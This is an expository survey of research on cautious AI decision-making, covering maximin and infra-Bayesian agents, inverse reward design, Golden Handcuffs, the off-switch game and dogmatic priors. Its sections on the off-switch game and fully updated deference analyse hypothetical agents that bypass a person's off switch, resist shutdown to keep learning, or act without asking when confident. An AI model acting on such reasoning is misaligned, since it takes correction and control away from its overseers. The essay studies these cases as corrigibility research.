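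Infra-Bayesianism, which the researcher Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor introduced in 2020, combines averaging with worst cases. Where the agent has probabilities, it averages. Where it faces Knightian uncertainty, for which it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers the worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind. In the simplest form, its beliefs are a set $\Psi$ of probability distributions, and it values a plan with total reward $f$ at

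$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f].$$

In the full version, each distribution also has a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, so the plan's value under that distribution is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$. When an observation rules out a course of events, the offset includes the reward the plan would have earned there. Without the offset, an agent that recalculated the worst case after every observation could abandon a plan it had rightly chosen at the start. If the set has only one member, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian, and in four test problems it behaved identically to a standard Bayesian agent.

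One of Aryal and colleagues' experiments is a bandit problem with two gambles, or arms. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The maximin agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4, and would do so no matter how often the first arm paid more. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, but one with a prior wrongly concentrated on probabilities that favor the first arm would choose the first.

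### The trap bandit

In a second experiment, the agents can learn something. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents do not know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of losing 1,000. A safe world has no such losses. All the agents have the same prior over which arm pays more. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky, whereas the maximin agent treats this as Knightian uncertainty. Two of the Bayesian agents are greedy and always choose the arm with the higher expected reward. Another two explore by Thompson sampling, in which they draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior and act as if it were true.

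| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
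| 1% | Maximin | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of the loss on each pull of the trap. Each such pull then adds an average of 9.6 to the regret, so the maximin agent's median run contains one. It cannot avoid the trap entirely, because it must first find out which arm gives the higher reward. The greedy agent with the wrong prior pulled the trap about 63 times in its median run. Each pull without a loss made it slightly more confident that the world was safe, and it had no strong evidence to the contrary until it lost 1,000.

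In the mostly safe worlds, the maximin agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in its median run. It gathered almost no evidence that the world was safe, because it avoided the only arm that could have provided any.

On the same figures, an agent that knows which arm gives more reward and assigns the risk a probability $a$ expects $0.7-10a$ from the trap and 0.3 from the other arm, so it chooses the trap only if $a$ is below 0.04. A Bayesian agent that put the risk at 5 per cent when it was really 99 per cent would still have avoided the trap. The maximin agent has the advantage that its designers did not have to place the prior on the right side of 4 per cent, but they did have to include the risky world among its hypotheses.

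The experiment provides limited evidence about lost options because the task has no changing state, and the agent can still pull either arm after losing 1,000. The large loss stands in for irreversibility. Aryal and colleagues did not test an option-preservation penalty. A relative reachability penalty would have been zero for both arms, since neither closes off any states.

Suppose instead that the catastrophe also destroyed the machine. The optimistic agent would expect this on one pull in 10,000, and it prefers the trap by 0.3 per pull, so a penalty for destroying the machine would have to exceed 3,000, on top of the loss of 1,000, to change its choice. A fixed penalty of just over 0.3 on each pull of the trap would also work, but the designers would have to know which arm was the trap.

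### Worst cases over possible rewards

Researchers had used worst-case planning to deal with badly written rewards some years earlier. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants. She has considered only certain training environments, so the reward shows what she wants there and may mean nothing elsewhere. If $\tilde w$ is the set of weights she writes and $w^*$ the set she has in mind, the model is

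$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi\,]\big).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of the path the robot takes in the training environment when it follows $\tilde w$, such as how much grass it crosses. $\beta$ is how good the designer is at writing rewards. She is likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a posterior over $w^*$.

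In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she forgets to mention it. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior includes rewards that make lava terrible. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest. On test maps with 5 per cent lava, it mostly avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only raw measurements, but less well when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which develops the method further, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward has low variance across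 the posterior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because maximising expected reward under a posterior over rewards is the same as maximising the average reward, so it would not use the uncertainty they had represented. That is true of a robot that will learn nothing more about its reward. But a Bayes-adaptive robot that expects news from the owner does use the uncertainty, so waiting is worth 6 to it rather than 1.2.

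Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, much as a penalty needs a baseline. Suppose the robot must decide whether to break the cabinet and will get no news. If keeping the cabinet counts as 0, breaking it is worth 10 under one hypothesis and −12 under the other, so the robot keeps it to avoid the −12. But the designers could instead set the value of breaking it to 0 under both hypotheses. Keeping it is then worth −10 or 12, so the robot breaks it to avoid the −10. An averaging robot would make the same choice in both cases, because the differences in value between the two actions haven't changed.

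Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The best was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. They also acknowledged that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

### Respect for precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply maximin to the most probable hypotheses about the whole environment. A 95 per cent pessimistic agent considers its world-models from most to least probable, stopping once their combined posterior probability exceeds 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. A trusted mentor, perhaps a human, sometimes chooses actions for the agent.

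The safety argument depends on pessimistic world-models. For any event that has never happened, such as the robot cutting through a gas pipe, one such model matches the truth until the event and predicts zero reward forever afterward. The agent's observations so far can't favor the truth over this model, because both have made the same predictions. If the model is in the agent's set, the worst case for causing the event is zero reward from then on, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor choose.

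Let $\beta$ now be the share of the posterior the agent covers and $w$ the prior weight of the pessimistic model. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause the event is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}.$$

If $w$ is one in a million, keeping this bound to 1 per cent requires an agent that is 99.999999 per cent pessimistic. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that a program can recognise the event within certain limits of time and memory. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less, but Cohen and Hutter do not say how quickly. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

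In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain a similar result without maximin. Their agent averages over a Bayesian mixture of all the environments that a computer program could generate, giving shorter programs more weight. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the mixture includes environments in which the reward can fall to $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but might lead to a large loss.

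Suppose that the agent gives probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever from now on. Its expected value, averaged over future steps, is then at most

$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)q.$$

A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower, and stays in control until that value recovers. With $L$ at 999, a $q$ of 0.2 per cent is enough to trigger this. A mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions. The probability of a random handover at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000, though later handovers last longer.

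Ebtekar and Cohen prove three main results:

- Out of the first $T$ steps, the number at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for any small positive $\epsilon$. These steps therefore become a vanishing share of the total.
- The expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or lower is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment.
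- If the shortest program that recognises an event is $K$ bits long and $L\ge 2^{K+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the agent does not cause that event until a mentor has done so.

Together, the last two results imply that each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the $L$ that the designers need, which also doubles the limit on how often the agent may have to hand over for safety. The results assume that the true environment is in the mixture and that true rewards are never negative, and the safety guarantee is only as good as the mentors. No computer can run the ideal agent, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. They note that the agent also avoids harmless novelties and might build a successor without the same restraint.

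The theorem also covers only events that a program can recognise from the agent's history and its latest action. If mentors have already broken ten unwanted cabinets, breaking an eleventh is not unprecedented. The theorem does not protect the eleventh if somebody needs it but nothing in the robot's history shows this.

Golden Handcuffs could count as an example of either a cautious prior or a cautious decision rule. Its agent maximises expected reward under a prior that deliberately exaggerates how bad things can get, but a separate rule governs the handover at −1.

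### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can say much the same about maximin. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a finite set of possible processes with a known reward function and a fixed number of steps, a maximin policy is also the best policy for some worst-case prior. The robot that assumed the worst case between 0.3 and 0.9 behaved like one that believed the figure was 0.3. If designers would not defend 0.3 as a belief, the Bayesian may ask why they want a robot that acts on it.

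Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that an unrestricted worst case can be absurd. If every reward is zero under one hypothesis, every plan has the same worst case and the rule gives no guidance. They therefore minimise the worst-case regret, measured against an agent that knows the truth. The robot's largest regret is $12-B$ if it breaks the cabinet today and $B$ if it waits for the news. Choosing the smaller regret gives a threshold of 6, much closer to the correct 4.8. In their experiments, policies of this kind were more robust than Bayesian policies with a uniform prior.

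Another compromise keeps the prior but gives more weight to bad outcomes. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) account for future learning when planning, as a Bayes-adaptive agent does, but maximise the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. They prove that this average equals the lowest expected reward an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities, if it can multiply the probability of any course of events by at most $1/\alpha$. The adversary can make bad environments more likely, or bad luck within an environment, as long as the combined change stays within this limit. If $\alpha$ is one half, the 0.4 chance that somebody needs the cabinet doubles to 0.8, which raises the threshold to 9.6, as the needless penalty of 4.8 did.

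| How the robot chooses | Acts today if $B$ is above, with news coming | The same, with no news coming |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, correct prior | 4.8 | 0 |
| The same, with a charge of 4.8 for acting today | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Average of the worst half of outcomes | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Maximin, probability between 0.3 and 0.9 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Maximin, any probability | 12 | 12 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 6 | 1 |

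Moving caution from the reward to the decision rule therefore does not prevent excess caution. If the prior is right, every alternative in the table sometimes makes the robot wait when it should act. The maximin agent in the mostly safe bandit was likewise too cautious on almost every pull.

The result also depends heavily on which hypotheses the designers include. If they include the possibility that the cabinet contains something worth 1,000, the threshold under full maximin rises from 12 to 1,000. They might instead include the possibility that dry rot will spread from the cabinet overnight and do 20 worth of damage unless the robot breaks it up today. The worst case of waiting is then −20, and the robot breaks the cabinet whenever $B$ is above −8. A rule meant to make the robot careful therefore makes it destroy the cabinet even at a loss. A Bayesian robot that gave the dry rot a probability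 of one in a thousand would lower its threshold only from 4.8 to about 4.77.

The obvious answer is to exclude far-fetched hypotheses from the set. Cohen and Hutter use the posterior to do this. Infra-Bayesian agents can assign ordinary probabilities to some questions and assume the worst case only on others. But the designers then have to decide which questions to assign probabilities to, which takes some of the same judgement as choosing a prior.

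### A cautious rule or a penalty

Maximin doesn't require designers to choose probabilities, but they still have to list the dangers. A penalty such as AUP needs no such list, so it is more useful when the agent's prior leaves out the true goal. If the robot is certain that nobody needs the cabinet, the worst case is the same as the expected one and maximin changes nothing, but a penalty still gives the robot a reason to wait.

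The advantage reverses if the robot wrongly expects to be able to rebuild the cabinet without losing anything, since that mistake also distorts relative reachability. A maximin robot will be careful if its set of hypotheses includes one in which the cabinet can't be rebuilt, even if it thinks that hypothesis very unlikely. Golden Handcuffs requires the least specific knowledge of what might go wrong, but the designers need a mentor they can trust and an approximation that a computer can run.

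An excessive penalty can lose the agent no more than its own size, so a needless penalty of 4.8 for acting today loses a correct robot at most 4.8. Under full maximin the loss can reach 7.2, or 995.2 if the set includes the hypothesis about something worth 1,000. Milder risk aversion can fade as the agent learns, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) finds that a risk-averse Bayesian agent tends to underestimate the true value of its options, but by less as it collects data.

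Neither remedy is dependable when caution is too weak. Maximin alone would not help the agent with the sign error in Carey's example, because that agent thinks the risky action is worth at least 2 and the safe one only 1. But maximin would reduce the penalty needed from more than 27 to just over 1 if the agent had not yet learned that the unknown parameter $\theta$ was 1.

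## Whether uncertainty about goals keeps an agent cautious

Instead of adding a penalty or a cautious decision rule, designers could make the agent uncertain about its goal and expect that uncertainty to make it cautious. Michael Cohen (2019), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, points out that uncertainty alone is not enough, although many people find it intuitive that an uncertain Bayesian agent will hold back until it knows more. If the agent expects no future observation to change its beliefs about its goal, then however uncertain it is, it acts as if its goal were the average of all the goals it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

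### The cabinet without the news

If the odds stay at 0.6 and 0.4 but the owner is never coming back, the robot breaks the cabinet today whenever $B$ is above 0. If the news were coming, it would wait unless $B$ was above 4.8. Its uncertainty, usually measured by entropy, is 0.97 bits in both cases, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two possibilities. Yet without the news the robot acts just like one that is certain that breaking the cabinet tomorrow is worth 1.2. At even odds, the average value of breaking it would be −1, and the robot would leave the cabinet alone unless $B$ was above 1. A robot certain of the −1 would do the same, so this apparent caution doesn't come from uncertainty.

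Cohen suggests thinking about expected information gain instead, which is roughly how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. The owner's visit would give the robot 0.97 bits because it settles the matter, and a report from the neighbour who is right 80 per cent of the time would give it 0.27 bits. This measure is a better guide to caution, but an inexact one. A report from a neighbour who is right 55 per cent of the time would still give 0.007 bits, although it cannot change the robot's choice and so has no quasi-option value.

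The agent does not need a separate desire to discover its goal. According to a reply in the discussion of Cohen's post, it can imagine that somebody has drawn its goal at random from the prior and will score it on that goal, so learning the goal helps it score well. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the same discussion that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn. He talks about uncertainty because the change in the code is to replace a single known reward function with a distribution over reward functions.

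An agent can learn only a limited amount about a fixed goal. The robot starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the cabinet, so the total information it can expect to gain from its observations is at most 0.97 bits. Cohen believes that the total is finite more generally, and infers that the gain per step must shrink faster than $1/t$. That does not quite follow, because the gains could come in rare bursts, but a finite total does mean that this source of caution eventually runs out.

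### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but does not know whether a particular action would help or harm her. The robot can act at once, bypassing her off switch; propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The action is worth $U$, which she knows, and switching off is worth 0.

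Let the action be breaking the cabinet, and let the owner be standing by, so that asking costs nothing. If the robot acts at once, it expects 1.2. If it defers and she always chooses correctly, it expects 6. The gain from deferring is 4.8, and for any prior it is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}.$$

The robot's expected gain from letting the owner decide is the smaller of two amounts, the expected gain from acting when the action is good and the expected loss avoided by not acting when it is bad. Fisher and Hanemann's model gives the same result for quasi-option value. The robot leaves its off switch alone for the same reason that it leaves the cabinet standing until the owner has spoken. The gain from letting the owner decide is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure which.

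The gain shrinks as the robot learns, and also if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not somebody needs the cabinet, and the robot has to obey. At odds of 0.6, deferring is then worth $6-10.8\,\varepsilon$.

| Robot's probability that nobody needs the cabinet | Worth of acting at once | Worth of deferring, no mistakes | Gain | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
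|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | any |

Real people make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with a function $\pi(U)$, the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that

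$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's true worth. The second is what the robot would lose if her overruling had nothing to do with that worth. A car driving a toddler to preschool is fairly sure of what it should do and has a passenger with poor judgement, so it should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

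A robot that is certain of the person's goals will therefore defer only if she never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But exaggerating the robot's uncertainty to make it safer can make it less useful, as a needless penalty can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If the designers set the probability to 0.5 when 0.6 was correct, and no new information was coming, the robot would leave the cabinet standing and lose 1.2 on average, even with $B$ at 0.

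### Listening and obeying

By Good's theorem, free information never makes an agent worse off by its own reckoning, but Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that this result does not extend to deferring to a human. In his example, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to Alice has an expected value of 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the robot does better to book without deferring to her. It would still lose nothing by listening to her if it could then ignore her answer, but with a 2 per cent error rate it would book the hotel whatever she said.

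Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if the robot has a sensible prior. But he objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's goals correctly, and they now have to specify the prior correctly instead. He adapts an example of Stuart Russell's in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident that people would benefit and suspects that they misreport their preferences, it may go ahead without asking.

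Neth also notes that some agents may not value learning. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and a real machine has reason to doubt that it will. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. A cautious decision rule can therefore weaken an agent's reason to consult anyone.

The person may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

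| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant cannot tell the person which code it has. If it always asks before running the code, she should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. So the best plan sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person who knows something the assistant does not. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing limited communication can make the assistant defer less, and so can giving the person more information.

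Designers can instead reward deference directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives the agent 1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting itself down, and weights these scores so heavily that the task reward can never outweigh the difference between them. Such an agent waits regardless of what it believes about the person. Nayebi also proves that deference alone does not ensure a good outcome. To show that the outcome is good, he assumes, among other things, that the person switches the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse than stopping.

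### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for deference: the robot's uncertainty is calibrated, the person's decisions are informative, and the robot has no other source of information about its goal.

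Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An AI starts with three possible goals and is pursuing the first when it sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button. It infers that the true goal is the second or the third. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 4 on either, while people left to themselves would score 7 on whichever is correct. The AI should then let them shut it down. But it would prefer to avoid shutdown, study people until it knew the true goal and then score 10, if it could. If designers tried to prevent this by making the AI believe that watching people would teach it nothing, they would also remove its reason to defer, since it defers only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the true goal.

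Once the AI has learned all it can, it averages over whatever uncertainty remains, as in Cohen's argument. If the designers chose a bad prior, that average may be far from what anybody wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. The AI could settle the colour by asking people, but it would never learn from their answers that they do not want the paperclips.

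The objection concerns whether people can correct the agent, not whether it preserves other things. Suppose the owner is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so that deferring to her has an expected value of 4.92. If the robot can disable its switch and learn for certain from her diary whether anybody needs the cabinet, doing so has an expected value of 6. It therefore evades her control, but it leaves the cabinet standing until it has finished reading.

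Shah does not find the objection very compelling. If the prior includes the true goal and the agent interprets its evidence correctly, he thinks it would be fine for the agent to maximise expected utility, even though it would stop people from shutting it down. It would be "aligned but not corrigible", pursuing the right goal without people being able to correct it. Carey and Everitt (2023) prove a related result in *Human Control*. They give conditions under which an assistant shuts down when it should, including that it can work out the person's values from its observations and that it knows everything the person sees.

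Shah doubts whether designers can meet his two conditions. It seems hard to write a prior guaranteed to include the true goal, and Carey's faulty agents show what can happen when the prior leaves it out. It also seems hard to ensure that the agent reads the evidence correctly, because the probability of an observation given a goal is, in Shah's view, an arbitrary choice and not a fact about the world. For example, an owner who never throws anything away may treasure it all or may just hate making decisions. The robot has to assume some connection between what she does and what she wants, and watching her longer will not by itself reveal whether that assumption is right.

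Cohen thought the second problem might be solvable, but said the agent would need to understand its true goal well by the time it stopped learning much. Shah replied that this understanding need not be perfect, since a household robot can be useful without finding the best possible cleaning schedule. That seems right for cleaning, but a mostly correct understanding helps little with an irreversible choice if the agent is wrong about the value of what it destroys.

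### Goals that no observation can reveal

An agent can also expect to learn nothing because there is nothing to observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) distinguishes rewards that an agent does not see directly from rewards that no experiment could reveal. A woman in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa will probably never see the person she saves, but somebody could check. The paper contrasts this with caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition has no observable effects.

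In her simplest example, two hypotheses predict the same observations but imply opposite best actions. The agent cannot learn which is true, even though all its actions are reversible. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, so a Bayesian agent loses nothing by maximizing the expected reward.

The replacement does change how far the agent appears to fall short. Suppose the cabinet matters only if its long-dead maker would have wanted it kept, and no record of his wishes survives. With $B$ at 0 and the usual odds, the robot breaks it and expects 1.2, while an agent that knew his wishes would expect 6. The shortfall of 4.8 equals the quasi-option value when the owner has news, but here waiting cannot recover any of it. If the designers write the average into the reward, the better-informed agent also gets 1.2 and the calculated shortfall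 falls to zero, although the robot behaves exactly as before.

Kosoy's remedy is to define rewards by their observable consequences. She proves that some experiment can then always give an unbiased estimate of the reward, although running it may lose reward. She imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box and can check them only by opening a shutter, which makes the machinery malfunction and ruins them. The agent can expect to learn something by opening the shutter, so if it is Bayesian it will weigh that information against the damage.

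### When expected learning is zero

If the robot is right that no news will ever come, a penalty makes it more cautious even though waiting has no quasi-option value. A penalty of 4.8 that applies only today makes the robot put off breaking the cabinet when $B$ is between 0 and 4.8, which loses it $B$. If the penalty also applies tomorrow, the robot keeps the cabinet for good whenever $B$ is below 3.6 and loses $B+1.2$. Designers who distrust the robot's payoffs or odds may still want this caution, but the prospect of learning gives them no extra reason for it.

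If the robot wrongly expects no news, the penalty makes up for the value of waiting that it overlooks. Suppose the owner will come back with probability $q$, but the robot is sure that she won't. Waiting is worth $1.2+4.8\,q$, but the robot values it at only 1.2, so the right penalty for acting today is $4.8\,q$, which is 1.2 when $q=1/4$.

Waiting for information helps only if the robot will learn from it. A robot that thinks the owner has gone for good can still learn from what she says if she returns. But if it thinks her words reveal nothing about the cabinet, the delay does not help unless somebody uses the extra day to correct the robot.

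## Whether learning can correct a wrong prior in time

Agents that start with different priors often reach similar beliefs once they have seen enough of the same evidence, so the errors in a wrong prior may fade as the agent learns. Whether they fade soon enough depends on what the agent can observe before it does something it cannot undo.

### How evidence outweighs a prior

Suppose the workshop holds a hundred cabinets, and the robot only finds out whether anybody needed a cabinet after breaking it up. The robot considers two kinds of workshop. In a quiet one, 90 per cent of the cabinets are unwanted, and in a busy one, 30 per cent are. The robot gives odds of 99 to 1 that this workshop is quiet, but the workshop is in fact busy.

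Each broken cabinet that somebody needed divides the odds by 7, because such a cabinet is seven times as likely in a busy workshop. Each unwanted one multiplies them by 3. With the usual payoffs of 10 and −12, a robot that considers only the next cabinet stops once the odds fall below about 0.7 to 1, which takes about six cabinets on average. Starting at 9,999 to 1, a prior a hundred times worse, would raise that average to about ten.

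Learning can correct a wrong prior only if the prior gives the truth some weight, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The robot also has to keep receiving evidence while it still has decisions to make. If the workshop holds just one cabinet, the robot learns that somebody needed it only when no decisions remain. Other irreversible acts, such as one that destroys the robot, stop the evidence altogether. The optimistic agent in the trap bandit could recover from its first loss of 1,000 only because both arms were still available afterwards.

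Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example in which learning comes too late. In one world, an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$, but if it ever takes $b$, it earns 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and its first action may forfeit all future reward. Whatever rule it follows, it will lose at least half of the available reward on average in one of the two worlds.

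### A prior that evidence cannot reach

A prior can also prevent its own correction. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent. AIXI always satisfies the first condition, because it gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate. Its predictions about the results of its own actions also become accurate in the long run, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

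Their proof scales rewards so that the value of any plan lies between 0 and 1. It goes as follows:

1. Take any ordinary prior of this kind, any routine that a program could carry out and a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Imagine a "hell" environment. As long as the agent keeps to the routine, it behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. After the first departure, it pays 0 forever.
3. Form a new prior that gives hell a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary prior the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.
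4. While the agent keeps to the routine, both parts predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their weights.
5. A departure is worth 0 under the first part and at most 1 under the second, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ overall. If the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from the routine, keeping to it is the only optimal choice.

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the agent values any departure from its routine at less than 0.01, so it stays with a routine worth only 0.02. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the agent leaves the routine only when it expects almost no value from continuing it.

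If the routine is to break everything in the way, a robot with the matching dogmatic prior would learn to predict its owner's complaints accurately but keep following the routine. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline would probably not stop it. The robot expects inaction to lead to hell, where it could reach almost no states, so breaking the cabinet would appear to preserve its options. A penalty that the designers set by hand would work only if it removed nearly all the reward the robot expected from its routine.

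Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, but there is no agreed test that would exclude them. AIXI's prior favours short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a language that produces a dogmatic prior makes ordinary programs at most 7 bits longer.

Much more ordinary priors can also stop an agent from learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to the reward never rising to 1, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so exploring is worthwhile. If the agent tries at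 step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the reward will never rise goes up to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again and won't find out if the reward rises at step 150. It discounts the future too heavily to keep checking, even though nothing it has done is irreversible.

Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent eventually behaves optimally if every hypothesis it considers is an ergodic Markov decision process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and if it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. Such an agent cannot have a dogmatic prior, because hell is not ergodic. Even if the world has no traps, the designers must build that fact into the prior, since an agent that wrongly believes in traps may never test whether they exist.

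### Agents that try everything

An agent could get past a wrong prior by exploring more than that prior recommends, but in an environment with traps, the extra exploration carries a serious risk of leading it into one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, the random exploration that two of the trap-bandit agents used, as a way to get AIXI past a bad prior.

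Cohen and colleagues consider strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, the gap between the future reward such an agent can expect and the most it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Suppose the agent has tried an action, such as jumping off a roof, only ten times and never will again, although it keeps having the chance. Some computable environment would have looked the same so far but would give the maximum reward forever after an eleventh jump. The agent would always fall short in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. So it must jump again, and the same argument applies after each further jump.

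If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7 per cent, and this falls towards zero as the attempts continue. The only alternative is that the agent loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The theorem applies to any event that the agent keeps having a real chance to cause, including the destruction of other things. It assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, but the existing agents of this type that Cohen and colleagues discuss try everything even without that assumption.

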